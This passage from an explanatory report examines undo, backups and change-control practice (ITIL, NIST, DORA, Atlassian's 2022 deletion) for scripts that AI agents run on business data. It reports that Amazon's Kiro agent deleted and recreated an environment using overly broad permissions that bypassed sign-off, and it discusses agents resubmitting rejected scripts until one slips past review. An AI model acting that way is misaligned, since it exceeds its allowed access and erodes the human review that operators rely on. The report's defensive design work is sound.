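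That condition matters more the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, because people build on the wrong data. When Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved copies of small text files that an agent had edited, they recovered the original text but erased whatever another person had written since. A program that merged the versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a similar test with SQLite, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so comparing the two would not have revealed the lost row.

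In a business, the later work may be in a different table from the original change. If a script cuts a price from $49 to 49 cents and 200 customers order before anyone notices, the shop can correct the price in a second, but it must still fill the 200 orders at a loss or cancel them.

The shop can't take back emails or payments once they have gone out. Restoring the statuses doesn't recall any of the 4,912 emails. Restoring the whole database from a backup is worse, because the email queue is a table in that database. The restore would remove the record of who received a notice, so the shop would no longer know whom to apologise to.

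The remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical programs, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a wrong notification, and treats a completed financial settlement as irreversible. The shop can send 4,600 apologies, and most customers will probably accept them, but by then City Hospital's accounts department may have asked for its $61,400 back. A refund sent by mistake is even harder to offset, because the shop has to persuade the customer to return the money.

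A "rewind" button in an agent's interface can hide this difference. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a harness can always roll back the agent's own context by cutting off the later text, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. After a rewind, the conversation may contain no trace of emails that customers have already received. The design in *Task-State Governance* avoids this by marking irreversible steps before the user confirms a rollback. Few systems go that far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27, and even fewer could undo an outside effect such as a payment.

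A backup can't undo a disclosure. If a script sends the customer list to the wrong company, the shop still has every row, so there is nothing to restore. Waghmare and Sufi put any delivery of content to outsiders in the least reversible of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message later.

They rated 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 outside the safest class, 115 were in the least reversible class. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.8 percent, which is based on how often agents make each call, not on how many kinds of tools there are. The ratings are only drafts, made with AI help. When one of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he agreed with 75 and gave 67 a more cautious rating. Even careful people can evidently disagree about what undo covers, so a business shouldn't let an agent decide on the spot that an action is reversible.

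### A television season without a backup

In October 2026, about five weeks before the premiere, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the edited episodes were gone.

TV4 investigated the deletion of a season of a Swedish reality TV series and found that a person had deleted it by mistake and no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The newspaper Aftonbladet, relying on unnamed sources, had blamed an AI agent that the production company Mastiff had supposedly let into its server. At first, TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of any AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*), but the story still spread under headlines such as TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The claim that the deletion destroyed hundreds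 of days of work also comes from Aftonbladet's sources.

The case shows what can happen when undo fails, though it is not evidence about agents. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a failed backup caused the problem. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the show will not air until 2027.

A backup can stop working without anyone noticing, so each month the shop can restore the previous night's copy to a spare server and count the orders. It should also keep at least one copy that neither the agent's account nor a deletion of the database can affect, a protection Grigorev's automatic snapshots lacked.

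### When undo can replace review

Some scripts don't need human review before they run, because their mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. If an agent rewrites a shop's product descriptions overnight and the old texts are in a tested backup, a bad batch will cause a few odd pages and perhaps some complaints, and staff can restore the old texts in minutes. Having the manager read every description beforehand would waste a day. The same goes for anything the shop can rebuild from other data, such as its website's search index.

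Undo works in these cases partly because somebody will notice the mistake. Systems that automatically reverse an agent's actions have trouble with mistakes that nobody notices. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order when a step fails. STRATUS records its agents' actions and undoes a change if a measure of severity gets worse. Neither would reverse the shop's cancellations, which finished with "Done" and exit code 0, unless somebody had built in a check for paid orders.

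So somebody still has to read the diff, but they can do it after the script has run. The script could run at once, with the old statuses saved and the emails on hold, and the manager could read the diff that afternoon. The agent wouldn't have to wait, though the manager would have just as much to read. This works only if everything that reacts to a cancelled order waits too, including the warehouse and the accounts department. YoloFS can hold back changes to files because it controls all of them. A shop with a dozen connected systems might find it easier to read the diff before running the script.

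The consequences of a run often come too quickly for anyone to undo it first. A payment provider may send a refund within seconds, and customers may start ordering at a wrong price within minutes. A backup doesn't help much then because the consequences are outside the database, and a restricted account doesn't help much because the script needs the permission it is using. For scripts like these, the manager has to see the diff before the run.

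## Change control in conventional software operations

Change control is the set of rules an organisation follows to propose, assess, approve, carry out and record changes to live systems. Companies had to decide which changes needed approval long before AI agents wrote scripts. These rules are a useful comparison because people write bad scripts too, and because researchers have studied whether approval makes ordinary software changes safer.

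### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes ITIL's definition of a change as "the addition, modification, or removal of anything" that could affect a service, even indirectly. Running the shop's script counts as a change because cancelling an order affects what the customer sees and what the warehouse packs.

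ITIL divides changes into three types, and *Change Enablement*, a guide from the university Metro State, explains how each is approved. A standard change is a routine, low-risk job with a documented procedure. The organisation authorises the procedure in advance, so staff can repeat it without a new assessment each time. A normal change needs its own authorisation and an assessment in proportion to its risk. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident. The unofficial ITIL v5 Compass lists the same three types for the latest version of ITIL and notes that an emergency change may get a reduced assessment.

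A "change authority" decides whether to approve a normal change. In many organisations this has been a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that meets to review proposed changes. ITIL 4 encourages organisations to leave more of these decisions to colleagues of the person who wrote the change, or to automated tests, and to have the board advise on high-impact changes.

### The NIST controls

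ITIL leaves most of the details to each organisation. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, is more specific. Three of its controls closely match parts of the practice for agents.

The first is CM-3, configuration change control. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change, approves or rejects it, and keeps records. Optional additions include testing a change before finalising it and using an automated system to block any change until the designated people have approved it.

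CM-4 requires organizations to analyze a change's security and privacy impact before implementing it. Analysts read design documents, policies and operating procedures to see what the change might affect. Under one addition to the control, they also try the change in a separate test environment. Under another, they check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work. These additions resemble a dry run and a check after the run, but the control doesn't require a list of old and new data values.

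CM-5 restricts who can make changes. Its strictest addition, dual authorisation, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to selected parts of a system. Both need enough skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements the approved one, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating these duties among staff to reduce the risk of collusion.

The catalogue also has a control for separation of duties. In change control, this usually means that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no one controls the whole process alone.

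An organisation could apply all of this to its software and still let one employee run an UPDATE on the orders table without review. NIST's description of system changes covers hardware, software, firmware and configuration settings, and the shop's script alters none of these. Under CM-3, the organisation decides which types of change to control, so the shop would have to include bulk changes to business data.

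### Atlassian's deletion of 883 customer sites

Many teams have a colleague read a script before it runs on production. The colleague might notice a missing condition or a command that deletes too much. But even a correct script can do serious damage if somebody gives it the wrong inputs, as happened, without any AI involved, at the software company Atlassian in April 2022.

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. In its review of the accident, Atlassian (2022) says it wanted to remove an old app from customers' sites because Jira Service Management now had the same features built in. A site contains everything a customer uses, including its products and their data. To delete the app, the engineers had an existing script that needed a list of IDs.

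One team requested the deletion and another ran it. Because of a miscommunication, the first team supplied the IDs of the customers' entire sites instead of the IDs of the apps. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of ID and deleted the matching app or site without a warning.

The script had passed three checks:

- **Peer review.** The reviewers looked at which interface the script called and how it called it. They did not check whether the IDs belonged to apps or sites.
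- **A test in staging.** The IDs did not exist in the staging environment, so the test could not reveal that they were wrong.
- **A first run in production.** The script deleted the app from 30 sites with no side effects. But the IDs for those 30 came from before the miscommunication, and they were correct.

The main run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April. Atlassian's monitoring did not detect a problem because the sites had gone through a standard deletion workflow. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46, while the script was still running, but Atlassian did not connect the tickets to the script until 08:53.

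iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes the company's chief technology officer on a second mistake. The script could either mark something for deletion, which allowed recovery, or delete it permanently, and it ran in the wrong mode.

Atlassian had backups and could restore a single site, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds at once without disturbing other customers in the same databases. Its first method took about 70 steps, partly because each restored site got a new ID that other systems had to adopt. At that rate the work would have taken three weeks. Engineers switched to a method that kept the old IDs and needed about 30 steps. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April, after outages of up to 14 days.

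Atlassian lost very little data, and it restored most customers' data to its state five minutes before the deletion. The outage was still a disaster for a company that couldn't use its own project records for two weeks. The deletion had also removed the contact details and site addresses that the support form required, so most affected customers could not report the problem in the normal way.

A preview of effects would have had a good chance of preventing this. The interface already distinguished the two kinds of ID, since it deleted a different thing for each. A dry run could have looked up every ID and printed "883 entire sites, with all products and data" where the reviewers expected 883 apps. Reviewers would notice that mismatch much more easily than the wrong kind of ID in a long list.

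The accident shows that a person's script can pass review, finish normally and still do the wrong thing, much like the shop's. We can't tell from one accident how often peer review misses wrong inputs, because companies don't publish reviews of the accidents that a colleague prevented.

Afterwards, Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites and committed to making deletions recoverable for a period, with a tested plan for reversing each one. Atlassian reported in a progress update that by November it had reduced the number of services that could perform deletions and was preparing a delay for site deletions.

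### Running on a small batch first

Atlassian's run on 30 sites was a sensible precaution, because it could have exposed a faulty script before it damaged 883 sites. But a first batch is a good test of the rest only if it comes from the same list. The run on 30 correct IDs showed that the script worked, but it could not reveal that the later list contained the wrong IDs.

Somebody also has to check the results before the script continues. Atlassian's main run worked through its list one site at a time. If it had stopped after the first ten and an engineer had tried to open one of those sites, the other 873 would probably have survived.

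A small batch can reveal things that a dry run can't. Suppose a shop owes refunds on 300 orders and can't tell from the dry run which ones the payment provider would refuse. The shop can send ten real refunds, chosen at random from the approved list, and see whether the provider accepts them. It can then check that the money arrived and the accounts are right before it sends the other 290.

The drawback of a small first batch is that any harm it does is real. Ten customers might get a wrong cancellation notice, which is bad but manageable, but even one disclosure of private data could be too many. A small batch also doesn't suit changes that belong together, such as moving stock between two warehouses. For the shop, a small first batch makes most sense after the sign-off, as protection against errors that the rehearsal didn't reveal and the manager missed.

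Atlassian's new rules for deletions follow this approach. Engineers first test a new deletion on the company's own sites, then extend it to customers in stages and look for irregularities along the way.

### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known research on change approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme. DORA surveys people who work in software about their organisation's practices and results, then groups them into low, medium, high and elite performers. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) introduced one measure for a lightweight approval process that staff clearly understood and another for a heavyweight process, in which an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes.

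Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation had the heavyweight process. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA also looked for a link between formal approval and a lower rate of failed changes, and found no evidence of one.

One sentence in the report is probably wrong on this last point. It says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavier approval went with fewer failures. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a 2018 book by three of the researchers, which found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate.

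DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads to bigger releases. If approval takes two weeks, developers save up their changes and release them together, and a large release can cause more trouble when it goes wrong. DORA reports that its data supported this hypothesis. The same could happen at the shop if the manager reads diffs only on Fridays. The agent's scripts would pile up, and the manager may get five unrelated changes in one large diff.

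The 2018 book went further and called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". A survey can't establish that, because it doesn't show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so teams with fragile systems would have more approvals even if the approvals did no harm.

The performance groups also depend partly on speed, so an approval that takes a week pushes a team towards the bottom group whether or not it prevents accidents. The figure of 2.6 is therefore weak evidence about safety by itself. The result on failure rates is more relevant, but the lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. These findings all come from people's reports about their own organisations, and they concern software releases, not scripts that change business data.

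Other surveys had broadly similar results. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) associates effective change management with more automation and less manual approval. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that better availability correlated strongly with effective change management, but not with sending every change to a board regardless of risk. These findings are also correlational. They suggest that boards waste effort on low-risk changes, but do not show whether careful review of the few dangerous ones helps.

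The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reviewed about a million changes, according to sysdesign-wiki. It found that change approval boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they considered, and that some had not rejected any in 2019. These figures don't prove that the boards filter nothing, although the wiki presents them as proof, just as a low rejection rate for permission prompts doesn't prove carelessness. Most of the changes may have been good, and some teams may have prepared more carefully because they knew a board would ask questions. Still, a board that never rejects a change has given no evidence that it can recognise a bad one.

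DORA's current guidance still relies on the 2019 findings and does not discuss changes written by AI. Its criticism of boards doesn't apply directly to the shop's manager. DORA objects that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, but the manager understands the invoices better than anyone who wrote the script. DORA still recommends approval by a second person, a colleague on the same team, along with automated tests and monitoring. The 2019 report adds automatic thresholds that apply even after a colleague has approved a change, such as a block on anything that would raise storage costs by too much. The shop's limit of 500 cancellations is a threshold of this kind.

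### Why regulated companies keep approvals anyway

A bank might accept all of this and still require sign-off on every change, whatever the failure rate. Its auditors want evidence that somebody authorised the change, and its regulator may want to know who did.

Compliance is a good reason to require approval for changes, but a poor reason to have a board give it. The 2019 report notes that rules such as the payment card industry's security standard often require separation of duties, and argues that a colleague's review can satisfy this if the system records who wrote each change and who approved it. Strict rules don't seem to rule out good results either, since DORA (2018) found high performers in heavily regulated industries. In the European Union, financial firms have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (also abbreviated to DORA) since January 2025. *How regulated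 organizations accelerate through smart approvals* (Fleming) cites the act as part of the reason for studying how these firms balance control and speed.

The same argument supports requiring a person to approve an agent's changes, even if a program turns out to catch as many bad changes as a person does. City Hospital will want to talk to somebody about its cancelled order, and that has to be a person. But if the manager who signed off never opened the diff, the signature only identifies someone to blame and gives no protection. An auditor can judge whether the decision was reasonable only if the record includes what the manager saw, as in the ledger that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose.

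### What carries over to agents

In *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, Tianzhou (2026) recommends a separate identity for the agent, and a diff, a review, an approval and a rollback plan for changes to a database's structure. He sees nothing new in this except "a new kind of author", because companies have long asked the same of people. His company, Bytebase, sells software that enforces such a process, but the claim is largely right. Terraform plans, peer review and restricted accounts all existed before anyone connected an agent to a database. But these controls rely on some facts about human authors that are not true of agents.

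A colleague can keep up with a developer who writes two data scripts a week, but an agent can write 50 in an afternoon. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". It also cites a July 2025 Fastly survey in which nearly 30 percent of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. Those figures are about code and are over a year old, but a person still takes just as long to read a large data diff. Asking for more sign-offs would make approval fatigue worse, so ITIL's idea of authorising routine work in advance becomes more valuable with agents.

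An agent's speed also causes a problem when the reviewer rejects its script. A person usually finds out why a script was rejected before trying again, but an agent can submit a slightly different version within a minute, and the reviewer could miss the mistake each time. Suppose a reviewer catches a bad change 80 percent of the time, and the agent submits five versions with the same mistake. If each review were independent, at least one version would get through 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real reviews aren't independent, since the manager would remember the invoices. But the harness should still show what has changed since the rejected version, and require a conversation with a person after two or three rejections.

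NIST's dual authorisation relies on two people who are accountable for the change. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, and when questioned later it generates a plausible explanation that can't be treated as testimony. Somebody has to be accountable in its place, most naturally whoever gave it the task.

Separation of duties is weakened when an employee asks an agent for a script and then approves it, because one person has controlled the whole process even though the author and the approver are technically different. For high-impact changes, the shop should treat the employee as the author and have somebody else approve. A second agent may well catch mistakes, but it can't fill that role because, like the first, it can't be accountable. If it runs on the same model, it may also misread the payment records in the same way.

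**Tests and reports.** Human developers also test their own work and describe it to reviewers, but a developer at the shop has probably heard colleagues talk about invoices and may remember them while writing the tests. An agent writes the script, the tests and the report from the same input. If that input doesn't mention invoice payments, all three will be consistent but wrong, so reviewers need at least some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Nolan gives an example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code review software. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but it rested on false assumptions about the company's system and would have taken down the production database.

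Separation of duties also requires a system that can tell the participants apart. If an agent uses a developer's login, the log records both the agent's and the developer's actions under the developer's name. Bytebase's product gives the agent its own identity and records who executed each statement and on whose behalf.

### Amazon's review rules in 2026

Amazon tightened its reviews after two sets of incidents that the press linked to AI. The company disputes much of the coverage, including the claim that it introduced one particular rule.

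The first incident happened in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed employees. They said Kiro, the company's coding agent, decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which took down one system for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

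Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and points out that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says no customers contacted it about the interruption. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to in the argument. A role with too many permissions is dangerous whoever uses it, and an agent may use those permissions in ways its operator never would. If the report is right, the sign-off rule failed because nothing enforced it once the agent had a person's access.

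The second set of incidents affected Amazon's shopping site. In early March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, and some could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times then reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). An internal document had listed such changes as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it (Fortune, 2026).

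Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and the mistake had a wider impact than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

Amazon tightened its rules for important systems in general, if the internal documents that several outlets describe are accurate. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company began a 90-day programme for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as those for ordering and payments. NDTV quotes Treadwell calling this "controlled friction". Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* lists the measures, which include review by two people, mandatory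 documentation of changes and audits by executives.

This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the programme covers changes to certain systems whether a person or an AI wrote them. That seems better than reviewing only AI-written code, which would have missed the wiki incident. By Amazon's account, a person made that change and the AI tool wrote no code, but a rule based on what a change could damage would still have covered it. Amazon has not published failure rates from before and after the extra reviews began, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reviews reduced failures.

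### Classing the shop's script

Under ITIL, the shop's cancellation script would be a normal change the first time it runs. It affects hundreds or thousands of customers, it sends emails that nobody can take back, and the shop has no experience with it. The change authority should be the manager who handles accounts, because a board of people from other departments would add delay and know no more about invoices.

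An order that has gone unpaid for 30 days can wait another day, so changing it isn't an emergency. An emergency might be a script that has just cut a price from $49 to 49 cents while customers are ordering. Restoring the old price can't wait until the manager is back from holiday. The shop could let any senior employee approve the repair after a quick dry run and have the manager review it the next morning. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies, which is sensible because people tend to send non-urgent changes through a special route meant for urgent ones.

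If the shop cancels unpaid orders every month, reading each diff soon becomes tedious. The script could eventually become a standard change, with a standing approval that covers future runs. BMC, a software company, describes a standard change as low-risk, well understood and fully documented. Twelve months without a problem aren't enough to show that the script meets all three criteria. A script that goes wrong in 22 percent of its runs still has about a 5 percent chance of 12 clean runs in a row. The approval should take past success into account but depend more on the limits placed on each run.

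The approval also has to cover one exact script. People often speak of "the monthly cancellation job" as if it were a fixed thing, but an agent that gets the same request every month may write a new script each time. The shop should save the approved version and have the agent request a run of it. The record might look like this:

```
STANDING APPROVAL 7: cancel unpaid orders

SCRIPT     cancel_unpaid.sql, version 4 (hash on file)
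SCHEDULE   once a month
INPUT      live orders table; no list supplied by hand

STOP AND ASK IF
  more than 500 orders match
  any order has a payment recorded in any table
  any order has already been delivered
  the script or a trigger on the table has changed

EMAILS     held for 24 hours
OWNER      accounts manager
EXPIRES    after 12 runs
```

Every run would still start with a dry run, and a program would check the diff against the limits. The manager would see the diff only if it broke a limit or if the harness picked the run at random for a full review, as it might for one run in four. The original script would have broken the first three limits in its first month.

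The line about inputs comes from Atlassian's experience. Its engineers were using an existing script and process, and a recent successful run had given them more reason to trust it. A standing approval based on that record would have allowed the main run. If a script takes a list that somebody supplies, a program has to check the list every time, however many times the script has worked before.

Some scripts should never have standing approval for large batches. The limits will miss some mistakes, such as cancelling the orders of the five customers with instalment agreements. This is tolerable for cancellations because staff can reinstate five orders and remove the emails from the queue, but the money from a wrong refund leaves the shop within seconds. The shop might let a script send single refunds under $50 without a manager's approval, but not 300 at once.

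The approval has an expiry date because the business can change while the script stays the same. Suppose the shop starts selling gift vouchers and records those payments in a new table. The script's hash still matches and no trigger has changed, but the rule about payments doesn't cover the new table until somebody adds it. Whoever introduces a payment method should have to check the standing approvals that depend on payments. If they forget, the manager still has to review the rule within a year, when the approval expires.
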